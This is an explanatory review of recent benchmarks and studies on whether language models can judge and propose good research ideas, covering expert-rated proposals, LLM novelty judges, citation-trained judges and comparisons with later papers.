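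Some other evidence suggests that discussion helped. Seven researchers gave strongly confident judgements after discussion, and for all seven, these matched the other pair's preferences more often than their solo judgements had. The numbers are small, with as few as two comparisons for one person. Averaging confident researchers' original scores with their partners' gave 57% agreement, so the conversations may have added something that averaging could not. Perhaps researchers learned which of their opinions to doubt. A researcher who learns that someone has already published the idea can lower the score or report less confidence, and either would make the remaining confident judgements more reliable.

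Baig and colleagues recorded the conversations and had Claude Fable 5 classify the main cause of each of 129 disagreements. In about a third, somebody had misread the proposal (17%), somebody did not know about earlier work (9%), or both people found the text confusing (6%). A conversation can fix most of these problems. In another 23%, the researchers had different expectations about facts nobody knew yet, such as how well a technique would work in new settings, and only an experiment could settle those disagreements. In 21%, they weighted or combined importance, feasibility and novelty differently, which an experiment might not settle.

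### The pairs that survived the filter

Baig and colleagues needed pairs with a reasonably clear winner for a usable test, so they kept a pair only if one researcher was strongly confident about both proposals after discussion and had scored them at least two points apart. Four researchers comparing three proposals for each of 45 seed questions can produce 540 preferences, but only 19 met both conditions.

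To get more pairs, they also compared proposals written for different seed questions, since all the scores used the same scale. That brought the total to 166 pairs. One proposal appeared in 40 of them, so they limited each proposal to ten appearances, which left 92 pairs drawn from 50 proposals.

Often no single researcher in the other pair had scored both proposals, so Baig and colleagues took one score for each proposal from someone who had not discussed it with the original rater, and checked which proposal scored higher. Excluding ties, these comparisons matched the benchmark's labels 77% of the time. They report 83% agreement on the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals.

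The filter makes the test cleaner but removes most of the hard choices. Nearly three-quarters of the researchers' scores were 2 or 3, so people choosing among these proposals would usually face equal or neighbouring scores. TASTE has no such pairs. Only eight of its 50 proposals got a 4 or 5 from the researcher who supplied the label. A model could therefore do well by telling weak proposals from decent ones, even if it couldn't pick the best of several good ones. The NeurIPS committees also had difficulty choosing among good papers when they decided which to highlight.

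Some contested pairs remain because the filter depends on one person's confidence. For 16 pairs, most of the comparisons with other researchers contradicted the label, so a model that sided with the majority would be marked wrong.

The 77% figure is also less reliable than it looks. The team used the same ten people's ratings to choose the filter and to measure agreement, which tends to make the filter look better than it is. Four proposals account for 40 of the 92 pairs, and without them, human agreement is about 70%. One researcher supplied around 40% of the labels. Four of the ten researchers also rated proposals generated slightly differently from another 24 seed questions. Agreement was much lower, and the team left these ratings out of the benchmark. A new panel would have to score new proposals under the same rules to show whether the filter reliably produces labels this good.

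A model could score higher than 77%. By the earlier calculation for two equally accurate judges, a flawless grader would agree with the labels about 87% of the time.

### How the models scored

Fable 5 got 60% of the pairs right at its highest reasoning effort and 48% at low effort. The other 18 models scored between 41% and 59%, within the range that guessing could produce on 92 pairs. Together, the 19 scores look very much like guessing. They average 52% with a standard deviation of 5.1 points, while independent guessing would give an average of 50% and a standard deviation of 5.2. The best of 19 guessers would also get about 60%.

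However, Fable 5's result is probably not all luck. More reasoning also raised its accuracy from 46% to 58% when it scored one proposal at a time. On the 74 pairs with different seed questions, it got 69% right when it could see the questions, which Baig and colleagues think suggests that future models could catch up with people. The ranking of models looks less certain. In the main test, each model had to predict a particular researcher's preference. When the team asked for the model's own judgement instead, Claude Opus 5 rose from 51% to 62% and Fable 5 stayed at 60%. None of these models is newer than July 2026, so the scores don't show how well the latest ones would do.

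Readers of the study objected that neither people nor models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. Each researcher had about ten minutes per proposal, including discussion, while the models did relatively little reasoning and could not search for earlier work. Only the researchers talked to a partner before giving their final scores.

More time would probably help the human raters with misreadings and forgotten papers, but it would do less for the 44% of disagreements that came from different expectations or priorities. Among the models, only Fable 5 clearly improved with more reasoning effort, although a reasoning model could use the extra effort to argue with itself.

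An informal trial gives another reason to distrust quick choices. In December 2025, Baig and colleagues entered two model-written proposals, which they had picked as the best of 40, in a real selection meeting for the fellowship. The selectors were not told that a model had written them, and none noticed. They ranked one 37th out of 74 and the other last.

### Order and the seed question

Language models sometimes favour an option because of where it appears, so Baig and colleagues showed them each pair in both orders and averaged the results. Suppose a model gives proposal A a 70% chance of being preferred when A comes first and 40% when A comes second. The average is 55%, which counts as a choice of A, even though the order affected the answer far more than the proposals did.

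Reversing the order of the two proposals moved one model's probabilities by an average of 25 percentage points, the largest shift of any model. Some of this was general inconsistency, since its probabilities moved by 16 points when the team repeated the query in the same order. Fable 5's probabilities moved by only 4 points in both cases. Models that were more sensitive to order tended to be less accurate, with a correlation of −0.46, even though averaging had already cancelled the direct effect of position. Presumably, order has more effect when a model has little other basis for choosing between two proposals.

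The models also often judged how well a proposal answered its seed question, even though they and the human raters had been told that every proposal did so well enough and that they should judge the idea itself. For example, if the question is how to detect a hidden fault in an AI system, a model may favor a dull detection method over a valuable study of what causes such faults, because the method answers the question more directly.

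This matters most when both proposals answer the same seed question, as in 18 of the 92 pairs. For five leading models, a classifier judged that fit to the question drove 42% of the written justifications for these pairs, compared with 5% for the other pairs. Hiding the question raised the models' average accuracy on the 18 pairs from 29% to 47%, which is still no better than guessing, whereas other researchers agreed with the labels on 82% of them. The models' emphasis on fit to the question can therefore explain why they scored below chance, but not why they didn't score above it.

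Baig and colleagues also asked the same five models which proposal in each pair was more important and which was newer. The models' judgments of importance correlated strongly with their own preferences (0.56 to 0.83) but weakly with the researchers' (0.07 to 0.23). Their judgments of novelty correlated moderately with the researchers' preferences (0.36 to 0.51) but hardly at all with their own (−0.22 to 0.12). Giving more weight to a model's novelty judgments might therefore have improved its score, at least on these pairs.

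### Strong designs for weaker questions

TASTE collected separate scores for a proposal's research question and its approach, but its labels come from the overall score. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, kept the two scores separate. Their benchmark, SnyderBench, compares model-written proposals with the published work of James Snyder, a leading scholar of American politics who was one of Hall's advisers.

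Hall and Myers asked 19 OpenAI and Anthropic models, from GPT-3.5 to Fable 5.2, for an important causal question about American politics and a credible way to answer it. Each model made 15 attempts, which produced over 260 usable proposals. As examples of good taste, the models saw summaries of 22 Snyder papers. AI graders and PhD candidates in American politics then compared the proposals with condensed versions of Snyder's highly cited papers, without knowing which were which. They judged two things:

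- **Identification:** which design would answer its own question more convincingly.
- **Contribution:** which proposal would teach political scientists more about something important, assuming nobody knew the answers yet.

Suppose graders are judging research designs for testing whether voting by mail raises turnout. Comparing states that adopted it with states that did not is a weak design, because the states that adopted it may already have had more motivated voters. A stronger design is a natural experiment, which uses a difference that arose for reasons unrelated to turnout. If a law introduced voting by mail only in towns with more than 5,000 residents, researchers could compare towns just above and just below that limit.

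Older models mostly proposed the weak kind of comparison, and GPT-4's designs beat Snyder's only 9% of the time. From January 2026, almost all the new frontier models beat Snyder on design, often by finding natural experiments. OpenAI's Astra 6.2 won 93% of its design comparisons, according to *测试揭示 AI 科研能力分化* (杨, 2026), a summary on the Chinese news site DoNews.

The models did not make the same progress on questions. 杨 reports that no OpenAI model won more than half of the question comparisons, and that Astra 6.2 did worse than some less capable models. Only Anthropic's Fable 5.1 was clearly better than Snyder, and this one result could be luck because the test included 19 models.

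The design result is impressive, but nobody has carried out the models' proposals, whereas Snyder had to find real data and finish each study. The town-size limit in the example might coincide with another change in the law, which would ruin the comparison. Many of Snyder's papers are also decades old, and political scientists have become more demanding about causal designs since then. The comparison of questions favours Snyder because his highly cited papers had already proved interesting to other researchers, while the models' entries included nearly everything they wrote.

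### A missing skill or a missing standard

Hall and Myers offer two explanations for the result on questions. Models may not yet have learned what makes a political question important, or the quality of a question may not be a meaningful concept in a field like this, so models would have no definite standard to meet. To support the second explanation, they report that the human graders did not consistently agree on the quality of questions.

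But if the grades for questions were pure noise, the models' win rates would have been scattered around 50%. Most were below, so at least some graders must have leaned towards Snyder. The lean may have come from the AI graders, or from people who shared a general preference for Snyder but disagreed about individual pairs. For example, two people who each independently choose Snyder 70% of the time will agree on 58% of pairs even if neither responds to anything specific in the proposals, and their chance-corrected agreement would be zero.

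Graders probably agree more easily about designs because the standard is narrower. They can check whether the proposed comparison would answer the stated question, and researchers learn a common list of things that can go wrong. Judging the question itself means deciding what political scientists most need to know. The NeurIPS committees in 2014 also agreed less about a paper's potential impact than about its overall quality.

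Further tests could help separate the two explanations:

| Test | Result if models lack a skill | Result if graders share no standard |
|---|---|---|
| Graders compare questions from pairs of human papers | They mostly prefer the same questions | They disagree about human questions too |
| Graders repeat their comparisons a month later | Their choices are stable and resemble other graders' | Their choices change, or are stable but differ from other graders' |
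| Graders discuss in pairs, as in TASTE, and report their confidence | Confident graders agree more with people outside their pair | Partners may agree more with each other, but not with outsiders |

Comparing human papers with each other is especially useful because it leaves AI out. If specialists cannot agree on which of two published papers asks the better question, we learn little about what a model lacks from its failure to beat Snyder. If they do agree, and they consistently rank the models' questions below the human ones, the models are missing something that people can recognise.

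Hall and Myers also suggest that a good question may be a "relational good", something people value because a human made it. Blind grading should have removed that effect unless the graders could guess the author. A direct test would be to label proposals at random as human or AI and check whether the labels affect the grades.

The answer affects how developers should train models to choose questions. If models lack a skill that experts share, more expert ratings should help. If each expert has a stable but different taste, a reward model trained on everyone's ratings would learn a compromise that might suit none of them. Developers would then have to decide whose priorities the model should learn.

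## Language models as judges of novelty

Experts may never agree on which questions matter most, but whether an idea is new seems to be a factual question, because anyone can search the literature for earlier versions of it. Many systems that generate research ideas already use a language model for this search.

A search can settle whether an idea is new only if it finds an identical earlier one. Otherwise, somebody has to decide whether the differences from earlier work are trivial. Suppose someone proposes testing whether a diabetes drug slows memory loss in women over 70, and a search finds a trial of the same drug in men over 70. Nobody has run the proposed trial, but it is only an interesting new idea if there is some reason to expect a different result in women.

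Liu and Zhai (2026), in *An Axiomatic Benchmark for Evaluation of Scientific Novelty Metrics*, tested automatic systems that score a paper's novelty against a collection of earlier work. Adding a copy of the paper to that collection should lower its score. Two systems that compare texts for similarity lowered it almost every time, even when the copy was a paraphrase. But when Liu and Zhai scattered a quarter of the paper's claims across several earlier papers, the two systems lowered the score in only 66% and 53% of cases.

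### Uncredited borrowing in AI-generated ideas

Novelty ratings can also fail to identify ideas that are not new. Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, gave 13 experts 50 AI-generated research documents and asked them to look for similar existing work instead of rating novelty. Twelve of the documents (24%) were confirmed to have copied or borrowed heavily from earlier work without credit, and the share rises to 36% if unconfirmed cases are included.

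The different instructions probably matter, because a reviewer scoring novelty may stop when nothing familiar comes to mind, while someone told to find a source keeps looking. Finding the source was also hard for automatic detectors, which were right about 89% of the time when Gupta and Pruthi gave them the source paper but only 51–69% of the time when they had to find it.

Search has since improved. *Overview of the Plagiarism Detection Task at PAN 2026* (Greiner-Petter, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition in which language models merged two to four papers into a fake new one, and teams had to find the sources among 100,000 articles. The best system put 85% of the sources in its top ten results. But the organisers had deliberately chosen fakes with recoverable traces of their sources, and the teams knew that every document had sources to find, which a judge of novelty doesn't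 know.

### A test with clear-cut cases

Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues (2026), in *Old Ideas, Novel Problems*, tested LLM judges on ideas whose novelty seemed beyond dispute. They took submissions to ICLR 2026 and had Claude Opus 4.6 extract every passage in which a reviewer praised or disputed a paper's originality. A person checked 50 of these passages and agreed with the model's reading of 47.

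A paper counted as novel if most of its reviewers praised its originality, none disputed it, and ICLR accepted the paper with an average rating in the top tenth of its research area. The less novel papers met the opposite conditions, including rejection and a rating in the bottom tenth. This left 154 novel papers and 145 less novel ones. The judges saw only the abstracts, without any experimental results.

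Developers mostly use such judges on AI-generated ideas, so the researchers also paired each novel paper with an idea from Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had seen only the name of the research area. They assumed the AI idea was the less novel one in each pair. To check this assumption, a computer science professor compared 30 pairs without knowing who had written which idea. The professor chose the human idea every time, whereas the strongest judge had got 25 of these pairs wrong.

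The six judges were GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. They worked in two formats:

- **Single:** The judge decided whether one idea was novel enough for a top conference. The majority of three answers counted.
- **Paired:** The judge chose the more novel of two ideas from the same area. It answered six times, three times in each order, and an even split counted as a tie.

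Repeating the question matters because an LLM judge may answer the same question differently each time. *Rethinking Creativity Evaluation* (2025) reports that LLM judges of creativity were consistent across three identical runs only 40% of the time.

### One sentence in the prompt

A small change in wording had the largest effect. One prompt stated that reviewers for a top AI conference had found one idea novel and the other not, and asked the judge to identify the novel one. Another prompt asked which idea was novel without mentioning reviewers. The table shows the results for two of the judges on the 154 pairs of human and AI ideas.

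| Judge | Prompt | Chose the human idea | Tie | Chose the AI idea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Standard, with a definition of novelty | 77.9% | 5.2% | 16.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | Mentions the reviewers' verdict | 93.5% | 2.6% | 3.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | Only asks which idea is novel | 40.9% | 9.7% | 49.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Standard, with a definition of novelty | 86.4% | 3.2% | 10.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Mentions the reviewers' verdict | 100% | 0% | 0% |
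| Claude Opus 4.6 | Only asks which idea is novel | 72.7% | 26.6% | 0.7% |

Leaving the reviewers out of the prompt lowered GPT-5.4's accuracy by 52.6 points, to no better than chance, and changed its verdict on 55.8% of the pairs.

Opus 4.6, the strongest judge, was much more reliable. Its accuracy also fell by 27 points, but only because it declared more ties; it chose the AI idea only once in 154 pairs. With the standard prompt, it also judged 82.5% of the human-paper pairs correctly. So a judge can be sensitive to the prompt's wording and still be useful, but testing it on human papers may not reveal how sensitive it is. On those papers, the same change of prompt lowered GPT-5.4's accuracy by only about 7 points and Opus 4.6's by about 21, which made GPT-5.4 look like the steadier judge.

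Perhaps mentioning reviewers led GPT-5.4 to choose the idea that most resembled a successful conference paper. The effect grew when the researchers rewrote every idea as a short plan in the same format, so writing style alone does not explain it. But the AI ideas may also have been recognisable by their content.

The accuracy figures depend on the assumption that the human idea is always more novel, but Sternlicht and colleagues point out that the instability does not. If a judge picks idea A with one prompt and idea B with another, at most one verdict can be right, whichever idea is more novel. So even if GPT-5.4 was right on all of the 44.2% of pairs where its verdict stayed the same, its average accuracy across the two prompts could be at most 72.1% (44.2% plus half of the remaining 55.8%).

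The questions in the prompts differ, and because reviewers can be wrong, a judge could correctly predict their opinion and also correctly disagree with it. But a developer would use either answer to decide which idea is more novel, and for that purpose conflicting answers can't both be right. Some changes to the prompt also affected accuracy without changing the question. The standard prompt includes a warning against crediting trivial combinations of known methods, and removing this and similar warnings made every judge less accurate on the pairs with AI ideas.

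### More searching and more reasoning

Giving the judges five abstracts of related work hardly changed most judges' accuracy on pairs, though one judge's accuracy rose by up to 16 points. The search for related work may have missed some close precursors because it excluded papers from the six months before the submission deadline, to avoid finding early versions of the submissions.

The judges also drew poor conclusions from what the search found. One ICLR paper combined two known ways of comparing probability distributions, and its reviewers praised the combination. Without the search, GPT-5.4 called it "a genuinely new synthesis". After seeing an earlier paper on each method, it called the idea "a direct combination of existing ingredients". It made the opposite mistake on an AI proposal to link taste and smell with images and text. It first dismissed the proposal as a broad mix of known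 components, but after the search it called the idea novel because none of the five abstracts covered all of it. In both cases, the judge still had to decide whether the difference from earlier work was trivial, and the extra papers made its decision worse.

GPT-5.6-sol, a newer model with unlimited web search, scored 11 points lower than Opus 4.6 did with the five abstracts, and cost ten times as much. These scores are for single ideas and use macro-F1, which penalises both missed cases and false alarms and gives novel and non-novel ideas equal weight. Reducing the judges' reasoning lowered their scores by at most 7 points and sometimes raised them.

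Two purpose-built novelty evaluators did worse than a simple prompt to the same model. Running on Opus 4.6, the evaluators scored 56 and 65 out of 100 on the human papers and cost $30 and $78. Opus 4.6 with a simple prompt and little reasoning scored 74 and cost $2.43.

### What the clear-cut cases leave out

Choosing only the extremes leaves out the many papers in the middle and every paper whose originality reviewers disagreed about. It also leaves out papers that are original but poor, or excellent but incremental. Every novel paper in the test had high ratings and every less novel one had low ratings, so a judge could do well on the human papers by recognising good work without assessing novelty.

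Liu and Zhai tested LLM-based novelty scoring on ICLR papers from 2022 and 2023, when reviewers still gave separate novelty scores. They selected 100 papers with very high scores and 100 with very low ones, all with strong agreement among reviewers. For technical novelty, whether a paper was in the high or low group predicted the conference's decision to accept or reject it 93.5% of the time. One system's scores had a correlation of 0.69 with the reviewers' scores, but the correlation disappeared among accepted papers alone. The 0.69 correlation barely changed when Liu and Zhai replaced the summary of related work with one for a random other paper, which suggests that the system was judging the title and abstract rather than comparing the paper with earlier work.

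A better test would pair a rejected paper that reviewers called original with an accepted one that they called incremental. A judge that still picked the original paper would be responding to novelty. But the judges' instability is more worrying because it appeared on easy cases.

### Why judges choose middle scores

RINoBench covers more of the range, including ideas of middling novelty. In *Is this Idea Novel?*, Schopf and Färber (2026) built it from 6,410 submissions to ICLR 2022 and 2023. They dropped submissions whose reviewers' novelty scores differed by more than one point, so the benchmark still leaves out ideas that divided reviewers. This left 3,535 submissions, which further checks reduced to 1,381 ideas. Each idea has a score from 1 (not novel) to 5 (highly novel), based on its reviewers' average.

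Schopf, Schreieder and Aizawa (2026), in *Think-Probe-Respond*, tested six models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5, on 277 of these ideas. The models mostly answered 3 or 4, much like the LLM judges in the survey of preprint authors, which stayed close to the middle of the scale. On average they missed the reviewers' score by 0.8 to 1.0 points, while a judge that always answered 3 would miss by 0.86. Their macro-F1 was between 15 and 17 out of 100, while random answers in the same proportions as the reviewers' scores would get about 20.

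The models' written reasons were better than their scores and often matched the reviewers' arguments. Schopf and colleagues conclude that models contain more information about an idea's novelty than their scores reflect. To extract this information, they trained a small classifier to predict the reviewers' score from an open model's internal activations at the end of its reasoning. The classifier raised macro-F1 to between 20 and 25 and produced more scores of 1 and 5.

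That is only a little better than random answers. The classifier had also learned from 1,104 scored examples how often reviewers use each score, information that a model given only a prompt doesn't have. So some of the improvement may come from using the whole scale rather than from hidden knowledge. However, fine-tuning the models themselves on the benchmark did not work as well, which gives some support to the hidden-knowledge explanation.

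### Claims that one generator is more novel than another

Researchers often use LLM judges to show that a new idea generator produces more novel ideas than an older one. Sternlicht and colleagues made such a comparison between ideas from Claude Opus 4.5 and the weaker Claude Sonnet 4.5. With Sonnet 4.5 as the judge, Opus 4.5's ideas won 38% of 154 comparisons under the standard prompt and 67% under the prompt that mentioned reviewers. Ties did not count as wins, so the 38% does not necessarily mean that Sonnet 4.5's ideas won more often. Someone who tried only one prompt could have reported either a clear lead for Opus 4.5 or no lead, depending on the prompt.

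Overall results can be steadier than individual verdicts. Changing the prompt altered 13–25% of the GPT judges' verdicts but moved the stronger model's win rate by at most 7 points, because changes in opposite directions partly cancelled out.

But a consistent result can still be wrong. *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment* (Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria, 2026) compared research questions written by GPT-5.5 with the questions that published papers pursued. In 50 comparisons, two experts found the papers' questions less obvious 78% and 56% of the time, while two LLM judges did so 8% and 18% of the time.

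Some of this gap may come from the scoring method, which gave GPT-5.5 five attempts and counted the best. If a judge scored questions at random without ties, the best of five would beat a single question 83% of the time, and GPT-5.5's win rate with one judge was 82%. The experts agreed with each other in only 60% of cases. A fairer test would compare one randomly chosen AI question with each human question.

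A published result in which a new hypothesis generator beats others on novelty means little if it comes from one judge and one prompt. It deserves more trust if it holds across several judges and prompts, if the researchers report ties, and if experts who don't know which system produced each idea also prefer the new generator's ideas. The experts should also search the literature for earlier versions of the winning ideas, since a generator could win by paraphrasing obscure papers.

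A judge's novelty scores are even weaker evidence if the generator used the same judge to select its ideas, or was trained with that judge's scores as part of its reward. The generator may be overoptimised for that judge, so its developers should at least test it with a different one.

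## Citations, journal decisions and later papers as the measure of a good idea

An LLM judge given only a prompt has to guess what researchers value. Several groups have instead used the scientific record, training or testing models on which papers researchers cited, which journals published them, or what a field went on to study.

### Training a judge to predict citations

In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) define taste as the ability to judge and propose ideas with long-term impact, and measure impact by citations. They made 720,341 pairs from 2.1 million arXiv papers published up to 2024. The papers in each pair came from the same subfield and about the same date, but one had at least eight more citations than the other, and the difference was at least 30% of the more-cited paper's total. A paper with 30 citations could therefore be paired with one that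 had 20, but a paper with 100 could not be paired with one that had 80.

Tong and colleagues used these pairs to train a language model called Scientific Judge. It reads the titles, abstracts and publication dates of two papers, reasons about them, and predicts which has more citations. The reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. They call the approach reinforcement learning from community feedback. It turns a question of taste into a verifiable task, since anyone can look up the citation counts, but those counts verify only the prediction about citations.

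The main test used 1,000 new pairs with wider citation gaps, each at least 32 citations and at least half the more-cited paper's total. The Judge compared each pair in both orders and had to be right both times. Choosing a paper by one coin toss per pair and keeping that choice in both orders would score 50% under this rule, while always picking the paper shown first would score zero.

| Model | Computer science | Mathematics | Physics | Other fields | Overall |
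|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B before training | 73.4% | 79.9% | 64.4% | 63.9% | 69.7% |
| Scientific Judge, trained from Qwen3-30B | 83.5% | 89.7% | 81.2% | 77.4% | 82.7% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking, without special training | 87.5% | 84.8% | 77.4% | 78.4% | 81.6% |

Training clearly helped. The lead over GPT-5.4 is only 11 pairs in 1,000, which could be chance, and GPT-5.4 was better in computer science. The more useful result is that a fairly small open model can match a much larger one at this task.

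The Judge scored 83.1% on 904 pairs of papers from 2025, after its training data ended, compared with 71.7% for the untrained model. On papers from the last four months of 2025, which the underlying model could not have seen, the Judge scored 81.4%. Tong and colleagues took these citation counts in July 2026, when the papers were between about 7 and 19 months old. The test therefore shows that the Judge can predict early popularity, but it does not show whether the Judge can predict which papers will matter in twenty years.

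Biology, which was missing from the training data, was harder. On 160 pairs of biology preprints, accuracy rose only from 65.0% to 70.6%, even though the more cited paper in each pair had at least four times as many citations as the other. Using such a judge on laboratory hypotheses would presumably require training it on biology first.

*TastyBench*, an early-stage benchmark, also uses citations, but near-frontier models did quite badly on it. They had to predict from summaries how papers would rank by the speed at which they gained citations. The 38 papers all describe reinforcement learning methods for language models, and all had at least 20 citations. The models therefore had to choose among fairly successful papers on one topic, while Tong and colleagues' pairs covered many topics and were chosen to have large citation gaps. NeurIPS reviewers' scores also had almost no correlation with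 later citations among accepted papers, so a poor result on TastyBench doesn't show that models are worse than people at predicting citations.

### Rewarding ideas for beating each other

Tong and colleagues then used a smaller version of the Judge, with 4 billion parameters, to train a second model to propose ideas. This model, Scientific Thinker, reads the title and abstract of a recent highly cited paper and writes the title and abstract of a possible follow-up. Nobody has cited the follow-up, so there is no count to look up. Instead, the Thinker writes several ideas for the same paper, and the Judge compares every idea with every other. If there are $G$ ideas, the reward for idea $i$ is its share of wins:

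$$r_i = \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j \neq i} s_{ij}$$

Here $s_{ij}$ is 1 if the Judge prefers idea $i$ to idea $j$, and 0 otherwise. Suppose the Thinker writes four ideas, which makes six comparisons:

| Idea | Beats | Reward | Difference from the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B, C and D | 3/3 = 1.00 | +0.50 |
| B | C and D | 2/3 = 0.67 | +0.17 |
| C | D | 1/3 = 0.33 | −0.17 |
| D | None | 0/3 = 0.00 | −0.50 |

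Training makes ideas like A and B more likely and ideas like C and D less likely. The actual training used eight ideas per paper, which gives 28 pairs to compare.

Every comparison in a round robin has a winner, so judges can't give most ideas the same middling score. But this also fixes the average reward at 0.5. Four dull ideas receive the same set of rewards as four brilliant ones, so the rewards cannot show whether the Thinker is improving. Measuring improvement requires a comparison with ideas from outside the group.

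For this comparison, Tong and colleagues had three other language models, GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, judge the ideas by majority vote. On 200 papers, the majority preferred the larger Thinker's idea to the one from its untrained version 81.5% of the time. No person graded the ideas or carried them out.

The three models had to predict which "paper" would have the higher citation count, using the same prompt that the Judge had answered during training. The 81.5% win rate therefore shows that the Thinker learned to write abstracts that language models predict will attract citations. Tong and colleagues report that the panel picked the more cited of two real papers 84.4% of the time. But the abstracts of those papers described finished work, unlike the Thinker's, which describe work that nobody has done.

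The citation data seems to have contributed less than the headline figure suggests. When Tong and colleagues used the same small model as the Judge without training it on citations, the Thinker still won 73.0% of its comparisons. Most of the gain therefore came from optimising against an ordinary model's predictions of what gets cited, and training the Judge on the 720,341 pairs added 8.5 points. The fully trained Thinker won 61% of comparisons against ideas from GPT-5.2, 58.5% against GLM-5 and 43% against Gemini 3 Pro, but those three models also graded the comparisons.

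### Learning from the journal that published a paper

Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, object to using citations as a label. Citations take years to accumulate and depend partly on journal prestige and the authors' networks, and reviewers can't see them when deciding whether an idea deserves attention. The researchers used the journal itself as the label instead.

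The articles covered eight fields: psychology, economics, sociology, political science, communication, management, business and finance, and public administration. Experts sorted each field's journals into four tiers: exceptional, strong, fair and limited. An automatic procedure reduced each article to a short pitch containing its research question and theoretical framing, without the methods, results, authors or journal. A model had to predict from the pitch which tier of journal had published the article. All the test articles appeared after June 2025, and each tier supplied a quarter of them, so random guessing would score 25%.

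With about 2,100 to 5,600 training examples per field, the best model for each field scored from 55.0% in public administration to 85.5% in psychology. For management, Gong and colleagues also recruited 48 journal editors and editorial board members and 174 doctoral and postdoctoral researchers to place the same 120 pitches.

| Grader in management | Pitches in the right tier |
|---|---|
| 11 frontier models, average | 31.1% |
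| Junior researchers, individual average | 31.7% |
| Editors and board members, individual average | 36.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of the 11 models | 38.8% |
| Junior researchers, majority vote | 40.8% |
| Editors and board members, majority vote | 41.6% |
| Qwen3-4B, trained on journal tiers | 59.2% |

The majority votes exclude ties, which occurred on 31 of the 120 pitches for the editors. Each editor rated only eight pitches, so a pitch typically received about three votes.

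A small model beat a panel of editors at predicting what journals like theirs publish, but it was trained on 4,479 labelled examples from management, and scoring well depends on knowing exactly where the boundaries between tiers lie. The editors shared a rough sense of which pitches were better but put the boundaries in different places. Their agreement was 0.05 on a scale that counts only exact matches, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance, and 0.31 on one that gives credit for near misses.

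Models that had not been trained on the journal tiers did much better when they only had to put two pitches in order. GPT-5.2 picked the pitch from the higher tier 78.7% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so 77.3% of the time, even though Gemini had placed only 38.8% of pitches in the correct tier. A version of GPT-4.1 trained on the tiers scored 84.3%. A laboratory choosing what to test needs the order rather than the tier, and on that task the trained model led GPT-5.2 by about six points. Gong and colleagues report this comparison only for models, so it is unclear how the editors would have done.

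The trained models may also have relied on a pitch's subject rather than its quality. There were only 19 management journals, and each publishes more on some subjects than others. If articles about family firms, say, tend to appear in a third-tier journal, a model could learn to place any pitch about family firms in that tier. Gong and colleagues reply that if surface cues were enough, untrained models would not be near chance. This reply is weak, because the untrained models had not been given examples of which subjects go with which tiers.

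When Gong and colleagues tested the management-trained models on the seven other fields, GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 55.0% to 37.9%, and the smallest model's fell from 59.2% to 32.4%, about what frontier models scored without that training. Most of what the models had learned was therefore specific to management. They may have learned the field's real standards or its journals' favourite subjects, and a test on journals missing from the training data would help to distinguish the two.

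Standards also change. A model trained on management articles from 2015 to 2020 scored 46.7% on the 2025 pitches, compared with 58.3% for the same model trained on recent articles. The model trained on older articles rated far too many pitches as exceptional. Gong and colleagues attribute this to rising competition for space in the top journals.

They recommend using the models to triage pitches, not to replace reviewers. On the tenth of pitches where the models were most confident, accuracy averaged 94.6% across the eight fields. An editor could save time by relying on the model for those and reading only the rest, but this would give the clearest advantage to pitches that look most like what the journal already publishes.

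### Comparing proposals with next year's papers

Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaTaste*, ask whether language models propose the kind of work that researchers go on to do, whereas citations and journal tiers rank papers that already exist. They collected the literature up to the end of 2025 in four areas of computer science: machine learning systems, code generation, world models (which predict how an environment will change) and automated research. They had AI agents search this literature and write proposals, usually 300 at a time, then compared the proposals with between 1,136 and 5,188 papers per area published from January to August 2026.

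One measure compares the works that proposals and papers cite. If a proposal and a paper each cite 20 works from the collection and have 10 in common, they cite 30 different works between them, so their overlap is 10/30, or 33%. The measure scores each proposal against the most similar paper and each paper against the most similar proposal. It then combines the two averages so that agents can't do well by staying in one popular area of the field.

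The other measure compares ideas. A language model summarises every document under five headings: type of contribution, problem, motivation, approach and research plan. Another model checks whether any of the closest proposals matches a human paper under each heading. Rare matches count for more. If a fraction $p$ of the human papers match another human paper under some heading, that heading has the weight

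$$w = -\log_2 p$$

Among machine learning systems papers, 28% share a problem with another paper but only 4% share an approach, so the problem has a weight of 1.8 and the approach 4.6. The motivation has a weight of 1.2 and the plan 3.8. The type of contribution has little weight because most papers share it. If the proposals cover a paper's problem and motivation but miss its approach and plan, they earn about 27% of the available credit for that paper.

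Human papers don't match each other very often either. When scored the same way against the other 2026 papers, they reach only 11% to 14% on ideas. Zhong and colleagues treat this as the human level. The AI proposals reached about 18% of that level on average, and about 26% of the human level on citations. Writing up to 17 times as many proposals did not come close to closing the gap.

The human level may be set a little too high. A researcher who published in August 2026 could read papers from that spring, while the agents' library had nothing published after the previous December. Some human papers probably match each other because one followed the other, or because both responded to the same new result.

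Zhong and colleagues conclude that models find the right problems but not the right approaches. In machine learning systems, one set of proposals from DeepSeek-V4-Flash covered 1.8% of the problems in human papers and 0.1% of the approaches. But approaches are harder for anyone to match, and DeepSeek was weak on both when compared with the human level, reaching about 6% of it on problems and 3% on approaches. Llama 4 Scout reached roughly a third of the human level under every heading, so its results show no sign of a special difficulty with approaches.

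Some language models contain many small networks, called experts, and use only a few at a time. Fetching experts from slow memory delays the answer. In one of their examples, a 2026 paper describes retraining the part of the model that chooses experts so that it reuses the ones already loaded. One AI proposal was to do the same. Another was to predict which experts a prompt would need and fetch them early. The second proposal missed the paper's approach, so it gets no credit for its own, although it might work just as well.

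### Whether unmatched ideas are worse

A score for matching the community penalises any proposal that departs from it, whether foolish or ahead of its time. To find out which was more common, Zhong and colleagues had 11 reviewers score 96 AI proposals and 96 of the 2026 papers without knowing which was which. Half of the AI proposals had a matching human paper.

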